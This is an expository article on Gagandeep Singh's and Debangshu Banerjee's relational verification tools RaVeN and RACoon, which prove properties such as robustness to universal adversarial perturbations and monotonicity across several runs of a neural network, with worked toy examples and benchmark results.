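# Gagandeep Singh's work on verifying neural networks across several runs

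## What it means to verify several runs together, and why it matters

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves on every input in a specified set, including inputs nobody has tried. Most tools prove statements about one run of a network, meaning one pass of one input through it. Some statements worth proving, which researchers call relational properties, concern several runs of the same network together. An example is that no single small change to the pixels makes the network wrong on many images.

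Gagandeep Singh is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and advises Debangshu Banerjee, a doctoral student, according to their Siebel School profile pages. In 2024 they published RaVeN, written with Changming Xu, and RACoon, both tools for verifying relational properties. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who had no part in either tool, describe relational verification as "much underexplored" compared with single-run verification.

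### Networks and verifiers

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input list holds the pixel values and the output list holds one score per class; the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network alternates between linear layers and activation layers. A linear layer computes A·X + B, where X is its input, A is a matrix of weights and B is a constant vector. An activation layer applies the same non-linear function to each number separately. This function is usually ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

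Activation layers make verification hard. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear function, whose extremes are easy to find. But each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifying k runs together multiplies the number of ReLUs by k. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, which introduced RACoon, Banerjee and Singh (2024) conclude that an exact encoding of several runs is infeasible in practice even for small networks.

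A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every allowed input. Most of the field works on local robustness. The verifier starts from an image that the network classifies correctly, lets every pixel change by up to a perturbation bound ε, and tries to prove that the classification stays the same. There are far too many perturbed images to test one by one.

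A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. Tools that scale to larger networks are usually sound but incomplete. They replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler region that contains it, and check the condition on that region. If the condition holds throughout the region, it also holds for the network, but a failure may be a false alarm because the failing point may be one the network can't produce. Fukuda and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to run the suspect input through the actual network and check whether the output violates the condition. RaVeN and RACoon are both sound and incomplete, so a failed proof from either tool means "unknown" and should not count as evidence that the network is unsafe.

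### Properties that span several runs

Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the RaVeN paper, define a relational property of a network N by an input condition Φ and an output condition Ψ, each covering k runs jointly. The property holds if

for all X₁, …, Xₖ: Φ(X₁, …, Xₖ) implies Ψ(N(X₁), …, N(Xₖ)).

In the properties that RaVeN handles, Φ keeps each input within its own neighbourhood and also relates the inputs to one another, usually by limiting the difference Xᵢ − Xⱼ between each pair. If Φ did only the first and Ψ only required each answer to be correct, the problem would split into k separate local robustness problems.

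The authors' main example is the universal adversarial perturbation, or UAP: one small change that, added to many different inputs, makes the network misclassify them. Write Xᵢ⁰ for the original inputs. The input condition says that no entry of Xᵢ differs from the matching entry of Xᵢ⁰ by more than ε, and that for every pair of runs

Xᵢ − Xⱼ = Xᵢ⁰ − Xⱼ⁰.

The equation holds exactly when the attacker adds the same vector V to both inputs, since V then cancels in the subtraction. It is also linear, so optimisation software can use it directly.

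One could ask whether some V breaks all k inputs. Banerjee and colleagues consider this version too pessimistic to be of much use, because perturbations that powerful rarely occur, while one that breaks a large share of the inputs is already a threat. They therefore work mostly with worst-case UAP accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the most damaging shared perturbation. With Yᵢ as the correct answer for input i, and with each bracket worth 1 if the equation inside is true and 0 otherwise, it is

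a = (1/k) · min over all V with ‖V‖∞ ≤ ε of Σᵢ [N(Xᵢ⁰ + V) = Yᵢ].

The notation ‖V‖∞ ≤ ε means that no entry of V is larger than ε in absolute value. An incomplete verifier cannot in general compute *a* exactly. It returns a proven lower bound on *a*, and a higher bound is better.

Worst-case Hamming distance applies the same idea to strings. The input is a row of images of binary digits, all with the same perturbation, and the distance is the largest number of digits that the network can misread. For k images this is k·(1 − a), so a verifier gives an upper limit, and lower is better. The measure suits tasks such as reading a CAPTCHA, where a user cares about the whole string.

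Monotonicity, which involves no attacker, means that raising one input feature, with the others fixed, never moves the output in the wrong direction. In the RaVeN paper's example, a model of house prices should never value a house lower because it has more rooms. Formally, there are two runs, with inputs X₁ and X₂, both near a given house and identical except that X₁ has the higher value in the chosen feature. The outputs must satisfy N(X₁) ≥ N(X₂), or the reverse if the feature should lower the price. Fairness can be expressed in the same way, by requiring the output to stay the same when a sensitive feature such as sex changes and everything else is fixed.

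A single run is not enough to check either of these properties. Checking monotonicity, for example, requires comparing a predicted price of $300,000 with a second prediction. Fukuda and colleagues add an example from control engineering, an adaptive cruise control that should not change its action drastically when its surroundings change slightly, wherever in the input range it is operating. Both inputs can vary in this case, whereas local robustness fixes one of them in advance.

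### A network small enough to check by hand

The RaVeN paper works through a network with two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and two outputs:

- x₃ = i₁ − i₂
- x₄ = −2·i₁ + i₂
- o₁ = ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₄)
- o₂ = −o₁

Input A is the point (14, 11), and the network is correct on it when o₁ ≥ o₂. Input B is (11, 14), and the network is correct on it when o₂ ≥ o₁. A tie counts as correct, so the network is correct on B before any change, when its two outputs are equal. The bound ε is 6, so an attacker may add any pair (d₁, d₂) whose entries both lie between −6 and 6. Two such changes are enough to show the problem.

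| Input | Change | x₃ | x₄ | o₁ | o₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (14, 11) | none | 3 | −17 | 3 | −3 | correct |
| A | (−6, 6) | −9 | 1 | −1 | 1 | wrong |
| A | (6, −6) | 15 | −35 | 15 | −15 | correct |
| B = (11, 14) | none | −3 | −8 | 0 | 0 | correct (tie) |
| B | (−6, 6) | −15 | 10 | −10 | 10 | correct |
| B | (6, −6) | 9 | −26 | 9 | −9 | wrong |

For each input, some perturbation makes the network fail, but in the table, the perturbation that causes failure on one input does not cause it on the other. A little algebra can establish what happens under the other allowed perturbations, which these two trials do not cover.

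Suppose we add the same (d₁, d₂) to both inputs. On A, x₄ becomes −17 − 2d₁ + d₂. The network gets A wrong only if ReLU(x₄) exceeds ReLU(x₃). This requires x₄ to be positive, which means d₂ > 17 + 2d₁. On B, x₃ becomes −3 + d₁ − d₂. The network gets B wrong only if x₃ is positive, that is, if d₁ > d₂ + 3.

Since d₂ cannot exceed 6, breaking A requires d₁ < −5.5. Breaking B as well would then require d₂ < −8.5, which is outside the allowed range, so no shared perturbation breaks both inputs, and the worst-case UAP accuracy of the pair is exactly one half.

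(The limit of 6 is not even essential. Breaking A also requires x₄ > x₃, which works out as 2d₂ > 20 + 3d₁, while breaking B requires 2d₂ < 5 + 3d₁. No pair of numbers of any size satisfies both.)

On the same problem, a verifier that treats each run separately cannot prove A robust, because (−6, 6) is a counterexample, and cannot prove B robust, because (6, −6) is another. The highest accuracy it can guarantee for the pair is therefore zero. Tighter bounds or more computing time would not help, because both counterexamples are real. Banerjee and Singh make this argument for any pair of inputs that can be misclassified under separate perturbations but not under a common one. They add that this is why verifiers that are complete for single runs are incomplete for relational properties. Only a method that keeps track of the link between the runs can prove the joint statement.

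### Why the authors think this matters

Part of the case for verifying several runs together is an argument for verification in general. In *Trust and Safety with Certified AI*, an invited talk at a workshop on formal verification, Singh (2023) objected to the standard practice of measuring a network on a finite set of test inputs, which "cannot ensure DNN safety on inputs in the wild" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Singh proposed "certified AI" instead, meaning networks with proofs that cover infinitely many unseen inputs. *Keeping chatbots free of biases* (Adams, 2024), a university news article, quotes Singh making the same complaint about the benchmark testing of language models. In the abstract of a more recent online seminar, *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, Singh called formal verification "a necessary foundation" for trustworthy systems at scale. Singh's home page contrasts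 an approach summed up as "IT WORKS" with principled methods.

These statements would justify single-run verification just as well. The papers' argument for relational properties depends on what an attacker can realistically do. Banerjee and colleagues observe that an attacker needs perfect knowledge of the inputs the network is processing to craft a separate perturbation for each one. They call such attacks unrealistic and consider robustness against them too conservative a measure of how a network would perform in practice.

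They cite attacks on three kinds of system. Li, Qu and Li (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, composed background music that stops Amazon's Alexa from recognising its wake word. Played over the air, the music cut Alexa's F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false detections, from 92.5% to 11.0%. Other music at the same volume lowered the score less. An attacker does not know in advance exactly how or when somebody will speak, so one piece of music has to work against many utterances. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly translucent sticker over a camera lens, so that a single pattern affected every picture and made the classifier misidentify objects of a chosen type. The third example is a 2023 study by Singh, Xu and three other researchers of attacks on wireless systems that use machine learning.

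Shared perturbations can also arise without an attacker. Banerjee and Singh mention faulty input devices that distort everything they record in the same way. A scanner with dirty glass would be a simple case. For a bank reading account numbers, the worst-case Hamming distance is the largest number of digits that such a distortion could cause the network to misread. Banerjee says the project's goal is trustworthy deployment in financial and scientific applications.

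### How far the case holds

A certificate against shared perturbations does not cover an attacker who sees each input before choosing how to change it. The small network has a UAP accuracy of one half, but an attacker who can choose a different change for each input can get both A and B misclassified. Anyone who prepares a file for a classifier, such as a spam filter or a check on uploaded images, can attack this way because they know exactly what the file contains. In those settings, local robustness is the right property to verify, and a higher UAP accuracy is not a reason for confidence.

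The cited attacks show that shared attacks are practical, but they do not quite establish that tailored ones are unrealistic. Li and colleagues themselves describe earlier physical attacks that altered the object in view, for instance by putting a sticker on it. Such an attacker has chosen the object, but the sticker still has to work from many angles and distances, so the attack falls somewhere between shared and tailored.

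The equation Xᵢ − Xⱼ = Xᵢ⁰ − Xⱼ⁰ also does not exactly describe the physical attacks. It requires the change to add the same numbers to every input. A translucent sticker lets part of the scene through, so its effect on a pixel presumably depends on what was behind it, and music will overlap with different utterances at different moments. RaVeN's general input condition allows the difference between two inputs to vary within a range, which could cover some of this variation, but the standard UAP certificate assumes that the change is identical for every input.

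Singh's complaint about finite test sets also applies in part to the certificates. Each certificate covers infinitely many perturbations, but only of k particular images, and k is between 5 and 20 in the experiments on UAP accuracy. Banerjee and Singh rely on a 2023 result by Yi Zeng and colleagues, who showed how to estimate UAP accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs from certificates on randomly chosen sets of k images. For unseen images, this gives a statistical estimate, which is weaker than a proof.

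A single-run verifier can also give a guarantee against shared perturbations, because an attacker who must use one change for all inputs has fewer options than one who can choose a change for each. The share of inputs that the verifier proves robust is therefore a valid lower bound on worst-case UAP accuracy. A relational tool can add little when that share is high, but the bound may be very loose when it is low, as with A and B, where the bound is 0 and the true value is one half. For UAP accuracy and Hamming distance, the practical value of RaVeN and RACoon depends on how much of this gap they close on real networks and how long they take.

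Monotonicity and fairness do not depend on the dispute about attackers. Both are defined by comparing two runs, so verifying each run separately is no substitute for verifying them together. These properties seem the strongest reason to build relational verifiers, even though most of the experiments in Singh's work are about universal perturbations.

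## RaVeN: bounding the difference between two runs

RaVeN uses the link between runs at every layer of the network. For each neuron, it bounds how much the value can differ between two runs. Banerjee and colleagues compare RaVeN with two earlier approaches that make little or no use of the link.

### The two earlier approaches

Independent verification runs an ordinary verifier on each input and counts the inputs it proves robust. Banerjee and colleagues credit this baseline to Khedr and Shoukry's *CertiFair* (2022), a tool for proving that a classifier gives the same answer to any two people with similar features. CertiFair places two unconnected copies of the network side by side, so that a property of two runs becomes a property of one run of a larger "product" network, which existing verifiers can handle. Banerjee and colleagues describe this approach as treating the runs as independent,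 which is true of the baseline they ran but not quite true of CertiFair, because its verifier keeps the condition that the two inputs are similar.

The input-output formulation comes from *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* by Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023). Their method uses a single-run verifier to bound each run's outputs by linear functions of its inputs. It then adds the equation that relates the runs' inputs and gives the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers.

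Each ReLU between the input and the output adds some slack to the linear bounds, and no constraint links the slack in one run to the slack in another. The solver can therefore combine the worst hidden values from every run, even if no single perturbation could produce them all.

The small network from the previous section shows the effect. The margin of input A is o₁ − o₂ and the margin of input B is o₂ − o₁, and a negative margin means a misclassification. Banerjee and colleagues bound each margin separately with DeepZ, a single-run verifier that Singh and others published in 2018. They report lower bounds of −13.25 for A and −31.44 for B, while the true minima are −2 and −18. The DeepZ formula in their appendix gives −32.44 for B, but the proof fails with either value.

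The joint analysis of A and B uses the larger of their two margins under each shared perturbation. If the minimum of this larger margin is zero or more, every shared perturbation leaves at least one input correctly classified. The input-output formulation gives a lower bound of −5.306 on that minimum, which is too low to prove this.

### RaVeN step by step

1. Copy the network k times, once for each run.
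2. Run an existing verifier, such as DeepZ, on each copy to get a lower and an upper limit for every neuron.
3. For every pair of runs, bound the difference between the two values of each neuron. The method for this step is called DiffPoly, and it is the paper's main contribution.
4. Put the constraints from all layers into one MILP, add the property to be proved, and solve it.

The MILP has a variable for every neuron in every run. Linear layers enter it exactly. If the input x of a ReLU can only be positive or only be negative, the ReLU is also linear and causes no difficulty. Otherwise x lies between some l < 0 and u > 0, and RaVeN replaces the ReLU with three constraints on its output y, which together form a triangle:

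y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

RaVeN needs whole-number variables only for the final property, which involves counting correct answers. For UAP accuracy, one variable per class and run records whether the correct class scores at least as high as that class. One more variable per run records whether the image is classified correctly, meaning that the correct class passes all these comparisons. The solver looks for the smallest possible number of correctly classified images, and dividing that number by k gives the proven bound.

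RaVeN uses k × (number of outputs + 1) whole-number variables in total, so five images and ten classes need 55, however large the network is. An exact encoding would need one such variable for every ReLU in every run. RaVeN avoids this by using the triangles, which also make it incomplete.

### How DiffPoly bounds a difference

Differences between two runs can be tracked exactly through linear layers. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b in both runs. Subtracting one run's output from the other's cancels the constant b and leaves w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ, where dᵢ is the difference between the two values of xᵢ.

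For a ReLU, let d be the difference between its two inputs and d′ the difference between its two outputs. The slope of a ReLU is always 0 or 1, so it can shrink a difference but never enlarge or reverse it. DiffPoly turns this fact into three rules:

- If d is never negative, then 0 ≤ d′ ≤ d.
- If d is never positive, then d ≤ d′ ≤ 0.
- If d can take either sign and lies between L < 0 and U > 0, then L(U − d)/(U − L) ≤ d′ ≤ U(d − L)/(U − L).

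The rule for mixed signs is the loosest, so knowing the sign of a difference helps a lot. For example, with L = −4 and U = 4, the formula allows the two outputs to differ by up to 2 in either direction when d = 0, even though they must then be equal.

DiffPoly also uses the limits from step 2. If both inputs are certain to be positive, the ReLU leaves the difference unchanged, and if both are certain to be negative, the output difference is zero. In other cases, DiffPoly can subtract one run's linear bounds from the other's. Several rules often apply to the same neuron. To save time, DiffPoly carries forward only the numerically tightest lower and upper bounds at that point, but the MILP receives all the valid ones. RACoon, the later tool by Banerjee and Singh, instead tunes the bounds of several runs jointly.

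DiffPoly turns a linear bound on a difference into a numerical bound by back-substitution, a standard technique in single-run verifiers. It replaces each quantity in the linear bound with that quantity's own bound from an earlier layer, repeats this until it reaches the input, and keeps the tightest numerical bound it finds.

DiffPoly treats Sigmoid and Tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions, the same way but with different slopes. Suppose the slope stays between s and S over the range that the two inputs can cover. By the mean value theorem, if the input difference d is never negative, the output difference lies between s·d and S·d. The two limits swap if d is never positive, and if d can take either sign, DiffPoly again uses a pair of straight lines. Both functions are steepest at zero and flatten out on either side, so s and S are quick to compute.

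Earlier methods also tracked differences. The zone domain, an older technique for analysing ordinary programs, bounds the difference between pairs of variables. ITNE, a 2022 verifier by Zhilu Wang, Chao Huang and Qi Zhu, tracks differences to bound how much a network's output can change over an entire dataset. Banerjee and colleagues say that RaVeN handles more activation functions than ITNE and is more precise because ITNE lacks the rules based on the sign of d.

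### The proof on the small network

Under any shared perturbation, A and B differ by (3, −3). Since x₃ = i₁ − i₂, its values in the two runs always differ by 3 − (−3) = 6. The values of x₄ = −2·i₁ + i₂ always differ by −6 − 3 = −9.

Six is positive, so the two values of ReLU(x₃) differ by at least 0 and at most 6. Without difference tracking, the upper limit is 20.625. This comparison slightly overstates DiffPoly's advantage, because the DeepZ limits used to get 20.625 allow ReLU(x₃) to fall to −5.625 on B, and a ReLU output cannot be negative. Correcting this lowers the limit to 15, still far above 6.

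Banerjee and colleagues also solved the MILP with only the layer-by-layer encoding, leaving out DiffPoly's constraints. The lower bound on the larger margin rises from −5.306 to −1.564, which is still too low for a proof. The encoding implies that the x₃ values differ by 6, but the triangles lose this information at the ReLU. With no perturbation, for example, x₃ is 3 on A and −3 on B. The triangles then allow ReLU(x₃) to be as low as 3 on A and as high as 4.5 on B, although the run with the larger input can't have the smaller output.

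DiffPoly's constraints rule out such combinations. Using superscripts for the two runs, the margins add up to

margin of A + margin of B = 2·[ReLU(x₃ᴬ) − ReLU(x₃ᴮ)] − 2·[ReLU(x₄ᴬ) − ReLU(x₄ᴮ)].

The first bracket is never negative because the x₃ difference is 6, and the second is never positive because the x₄ difference is −9. The sum is therefore at least zero, and the two margins cannot both be negative. The solver returns 0, which proves that no shared perturbation within the bound breaks both inputs. No tighter bound exists, because the shared change (0, 5) makes both margins zero.

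| Method | Where it links the runs | Lower bound on the larger margin | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output formulation | input only | −5.306 | no |
| RaVeN without difference constraints | input, passed on layer by layer | −1.564 | no |
| RaVeN | input and every layer | 0 | yes |

### Results on shared perturbations

Banerjee and colleagues tested UAP accuracy on eight convolutional networks, four for MNIST (handwritten digits) and four for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The networks have between 60,000 and 2.5 million parameters. For each network and each value of ε, they verified 20 batches of five randomly selected images and averaged the results. All eight networks were trained with certified training, which makes a network easier to verify, so the results may not hold for networks with ordinary training.

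RaVeN proved a higher accuracy than both baselines on every network. On the smallest MNIST network, the gain reached 25 percentage points at ε = 0.1. The input-output formulation hardly improved on independent verification for CIFAR10, which suggests that linking the runs only at the input achieves little in networks with several layers.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared RaVeN with MNBaB and α,β-CROWN, two stronger single-run verifiers that split hard problems into cases. Both are complete for single runs of ReLU networks, and they were allowed two minutes per image. The table gives the results for IBP-Small, the smallest CIFAR10 network, at ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The times are averages over the values of ε tested.

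| Method | Proven UAP accuracy | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| RaVeN | 37% | 8.4 |
| MNBaB | 25% | 23.1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 16% | 39.9 |
| RaVeN without difference constraints | 15% | 3.9 |

The difference constraints account for RaVeN's whole advantage here. Without them, it falls below both single-run tools.

It is less clear how much of the 12-point lead over MNBaB comes from linking the runs. Given unlimited time, two complete verifiers would prove the same images robust. MNBaB reached 25% and α,β-CROWN only 16%, so α,β-CROWN must have left some images undecided. MNBaB may have too, and if so, a longer time limit would narrow RaVeN's lead. Banerjee and colleagues also don't report attacks on this network that would put an upper limit on its true UAP accuracy, so the remaining 63% could be real weakness in the network or looseness in the bounds.

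The gap was larger for Hamming distance, where the task was to read strings of 20 binary digits with a small fully connected ReLU network. At ε = 0.25, RaVeN proved that a shared perturbation can cause at most 10 misread digits on average, while the single-run tools MNBaB and α,β-CROWN proved bounds of 18 and 18.5. RaVeN was also about 40 times faster than either. On a version of the network with Sigmoid activations, however, α,β-CROWN did better than RaVeN at small values of ε.

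### Results on monotonicity

RaVeN needs only DiffPoly to verify monotonicity and does not have to solve a MILP. DiffPoly propagates the difference in the chosen feature through the network and checks that the output difference has the right sign.

Banerjee and colleagues also split the range of the chosen feature ten times and verified each part separately, which tightens the bounds. Splitting is safe for this property because a function that never decreases on any of the parts never decreases over the whole range.

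Banerjee and colleagues tested five features of a Tanh network with 980 parameters on the Adult dataset of census records. They compared RaVeN with Pasado, a tool Singh co-authored in 2023. At small ε, RaVeN verified 92% of the features on average and Pasado 94%. At ε = 4, RaVeN verified 66% and Pasado 2%. RaVeN took 4.2 seconds and Pasado 36.7, while DiffPoly alone took 0.9 seconds and performed about as well as Pasado. The researchers mention splitting the range only for their own tools, so splitting may account for part of the gap at large ε.

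On the Boston Housing data, a specialised 2020 verifier by Xingchao Liu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with 312 parameters was monotonic in one feature around all 98 test inputs, at each of three values of ε. DiffPoly proved this for 96, 95 and 95 inputs, but took 0.02 seconds compared with 0.25 for the older verifier.

DiffPoly is fast and works with more activation functions than either of the other methods, because Pasado cannot handle ReLU and the method of Liu and colleagues handles only ReLU. But these networks are tiny, and the monotonicity experiments do not show whether DiffPoly would remain as precise on larger ones.

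### What RaVeN costs

RaVeN is much slower than the two baselines. Its average time for a batch of five images ranged from 2 to 23 seconds on the MNIST networks and from 8 to 200 seconds on the CIFAR10 networks. The two largest CIFAR10 networks took 200 and 185 seconds, and the MILP solver accounted for about 162 seconds of each. Independent verification took 36 and 16 seconds on the same networks, and the input-output formulation added almost nothing. Banerjee and colleagues point out that extra time would not help the baselines, because their bounds cannot get tighter. They also note that the field's annual verification competition allowed 216 seconds for a single instance.

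The number of runs, k, is also a constraint because DiffPoly analyses every pair of runs. Five images make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, so the work grows with the square of k. In the worst case, it also grows with the cube of the number of neurons. The pairs are independent, so a parallel version could analyse them simultaneously, but the 2024 implementation analysed them one at a time.

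## RACoon: choosing the bounds for several runs jointly

RaVeN tightens its analysis by adding constraints on the difference between two runs. RACoon, which Banerjee and Singh presented at ICML in July 2024, adjusts the linear bounds of all the runs jointly.

### An adjustable bound for each ReLU

When the input x of a ReLU can be either negative or positive, a verifier needs a straight line that never goes above ReLU(x). The line αx works for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αx then lies between 0 and x, and ReLU(x) is the larger of those two values.

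Every choice of slopes therefore gives a valid linear bound on the network's margin, but some choices give much tighter bounds than others. Many verifiers set the slopes by a fixed rule that ignores the property to be proved. α-CROWN, a 2021 tool by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, tunes them by gradient ascent, changing them in small steps that raise the bound. It tunes each run separately, but slopes that suit each run alone may work poorly in a joint proof, so RACoon tunes the slopes of several runs together.

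### A joint bound for two runs

Take two images, x₁ and x₂, and an attacker who adds the same perturbation δ to both, with no entry larger than ε. To keep things simple, suppose there is only one rival class, so each run has one margin. A single-run verifier supplies a linear bound for each:

margin of run i ≥ Lᵢ·(xᵢ + δ) + bᵢ.

The vector Lᵢ has one coefficient per pixel and bᵢ is a constant. Both depend on the slopes. With the slopes fixed, the joint question becomes a linear program (LP):

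minimise t, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, L₁·(x₁ + δ) + b₁ ≤ t and L₂·(x₂ + δ) + b₂ ≤ t.

For a given δ, the smallest permitted t is the larger of the two bounds. The solution t* is the lowest value of this larger bound over all allowed δ. If t* ≥ 0, at least one bound is zero or more under every shared perturbation, so at least one image is classified correctly, though which one may vary with the perturbation. If t* is negative, some allowed δ makes both bounds negative, and these bounds cannot prove the property.

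Solving this program again after every small change to the slopes would be slow, so RACoon uses the program's dual. The dual uses a weighted average of the two bounds, with nonnegative weights λ₁ and λ₂ that add up to 1. This average never exceeds the larger bound, so its minimum over all δ is at most t*. With the best weights, the minimum equals t* by linear programming duality.

The minimum also has a simple formula. Let aᵢ = Lᵢ·xᵢ + bᵢ, the value of bound i without any perturbation. Changing pixel j by δⱼ changes the average by δⱼ·Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ[j], and the worst change within ε lowers it by ε times the absolute value of that sum. Adding up all the pixels gives

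G = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε·Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ[j]|.

Linking the runs helps because their coefficients are summed inside the absolute value. If brightening a pixel raises one margin and lowers the other, the two coefficients have opposite signs and partly cancel. The formula also works for more than two runs, and gradient ascent can tune all its slopes and weights at once.

Joint tuning is never worse than separate tuning if both are fully optimized. Setting λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 turns G into the bound for run 1 alone, and swapping the weights gives the bound for run 2 alone. The maximum of G is therefore at least as high as the better of the two separately tuned bounds.

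Gradient ascent may miss the maximum. The bound is then less precise but still sound, because any slopes between 0 and 1, with any valid weights, give a true lower bound. RACoon resets a slope that leaves its range and computes the weights with a formula that makes them add up to 1.

### Two toy cases

Suppose the shared perturbation is a single number d between −1 and 1, and the two margins are at least 1 + 2d and 1 − 2d. Each bound can fall to −1, so neither run can be verified alone. The formula gives G = 1 − 2·|λ₁ − λ₂|, which is −1 if all the weight is on one run and +1 if the weights are equal. The positive value proves that no allowed d makes both runs fail.

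The slopes also need joint tuning, though that example doesn't involve them. Suppose the margins are ReLU(4d) − 1 and 1 − 2d. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives the first margin a lower bound of 4αd − 1, which is −1 − 4α at worst. Separate tuning therefore picks α = 0 and returns −1, the first margin's true minimum. But this flat bound is useless in a joint proof, because the other margin also falls to −1 at d = 1.

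Joint tuning picks α = 1 and weights of 1/3 and 2/3:

(1/3)(4d − 1) + (2/3)(1 − 2d) = 1/3.

The d terms cancel and the result is positive, which proves the property.

Banerjee and Singh found the same effect on four real networks, using one randomly chosen pair of images for each. Separate tuning with α-CROWN proved none of the four pairs safe from a shared perturbation, while joint tuning proved all four. Feeding the separately tuned bounds into the LP was not enough either. On one MNIST network, this raised the bound from −0.2 to −0.05, just short of a proof.

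### The full algorithm

Knowing that no perturbation breaks two particular images is only part of the answer. Worst-case UAP accuracy requires a count of how many images out of k survive, and k images have 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets, far too many to tune one by one. RACoon limits the work as follows:

1. Run a single-run verifier on each image and set aside the images it proves robust. They count as correct under every shared perturbation, so this loses no precision.
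2. Rank the remaining images by their lowest margin bound and keep the k₀ nearest misses, meaning those whose bounds are closest to zero. The experiments use k₀ = 6.
3. Tune the slopes and weights jointly for every subset of at most k₁ of these images. With k₁ = 4 there are 56 subsets, and each gets 20 steps of gradient ascent.
4. Put all the linear bounds from steps 1 and 3 into a MILP. The solver looks for the shared perturbation that leaves the fewest images provably correct, and RACoon adds the images from step 1 to that number.

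With ten classes, each run has nine margins instead of one, so four runs have 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations of rival classes. RACoon tunes the slopes for only one combination, the rival that looks most dangerous in each run, and reuses those slopes for the other rivals. Reusing them is also sound, because any slopes in the allowed range give valid bounds.

The MILP has the same form as in the input-output formulation. It contains every bound that the baseline would use, plus the tuned ones, so RACoon's answer is never worse than the baseline's when both start from the same single-run verifier. Unlike RaVeN's MILP, it has no variables for hidden neurons and does not grow with the depth of the network.

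Banerjee and Singh also varied k₀ and k₁ on four MNIST networks. On one with standard training, increasing k₀ from 2 to 7 while tuning only single images and pairs raised the proven accuracy from 26.5% to 34.5%. Allowing subsets of up to four images at k₀ = 7 did not raise it further and increased the time from 5.1 to 8.2 seconds. On the other three networks, the larger subsets added at most one percentage point at k₀ = 7. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairs, and extra time would probably be better used on a larger k₀ than on a larger k₁.

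### From k images to a whole distribution

To extend a certificate from k images to the whole distribution, Banerjee and Singh use a theorem from *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. Draw n images at random and certify an accuracy for them. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the network's accuracy over the whole distribution, under any allowed shared perturbation, is at least the certified accuracy minus τ, where τ solves

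(1 + 4τ)·ln(1 + 4τ) − 4τ = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ).

At 90% confidence (ξ = 0.1), the deduction τ is about 28 percentage points for 20 images, 17 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000. On one MNIST network, RACoon certified 85.5% on batches of 20 images, but the estimate for the distribution is 58%. With batches of 50, the estimate rises to 65.6%.

The deduction is the same for every verifier, so a ten-point lead on the sample remains a ten-point lead in the estimate. But RACoon's lead can shrink as the sample grows. On an MNIST network with standard training, its lead over the input-output formulation fell from 6 points with 20 images to 1 point with 50, probably because RACoon tunes bounds for at most six images, however large the batch is. On the network with the 58% estimate, the lead fell only from 16.5 to 15.8 points.

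Banerjee and Singh also left out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, so accuracy over all images would be lower than the estimates.

### Results

The main experiments cover seven MNIST networks, with k = 20, and seven CIFAR10 networks, with k = 10. Banerjee and Singh averaged each test over 10 random batches, so each CIFAR10 percentage is based on 100 images. Independent verification, the input-output formulation and RACoon all used the same single-run verifier, from the auto_LiRPA toolbox, which makes the comparison fair.

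The table shows proven worst-case UAP accuracy on six of the 14 networks. The "separate tuning" column comes from an additional experiment that tuned the slopes for each run separately, as α-CROWN does, and then solved the MILP. IBP, COLT and DiffAI are certified training methods.

| Network and training | ε | Independent | Input-output | Separate tuning + MILP | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
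| MNIST ConvSmall, standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48% | 50.5% | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, COLT | 0.15 | 69% | 69% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall, standard | 1/255 | 52% | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| CIFAR10 IBPSmall, IBP | 6/255 | 17% | 17% | 29% | 39% |
| CIFAR10 IBPMedium, IBP | 3/255 | 46% | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

RACoon beat the input-output formulation on all 14 networks. It gained 5 to 22 points on the ten networks with certified training and 3 to 6 points on the four with standard training or adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The values of ε also differ between networks, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference in gains.

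Joint tuning is new, but it accounts for only part of these gains. On the CIFAR10 IBPSmall network, 12 of the 22 points come from tuning the slopes at all, which α-CROWN could already do, and the other 10 come from tuning them jointly. Across the 14 networks, joint tuning added between 0 and 13 points to separate tuning with a MILP, with a median of 3.5. It made no difference on the largest CIFAR10 network.

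For Hamming distance, the best result came from an IBPMedium network reading strings of 20 binary digits at ε = 0.30. Independent verification guaranteed that a shared perturbation would cause at most 12 misread digits. The input-output formulation lowered this bound to 11, and RACoon lowered it to 3. For a network with standard training at ε = 0.10, the three bounds were 19, 18 and 16, all too high to be of much use.

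RACoon took less than 12 seconds per batch in all of these tests, compared with up to 3.5 seconds for the input-output formulation. RACoon can be faster on larger batches. With 25 images on the CIFAR10 network with standard training, RACoon took 19 seconds and the input-output formulation took 92, because the input-output formulation keeps images in the MILP even after the single-run verifier has proved them robust.

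### RACoon and RaVeN

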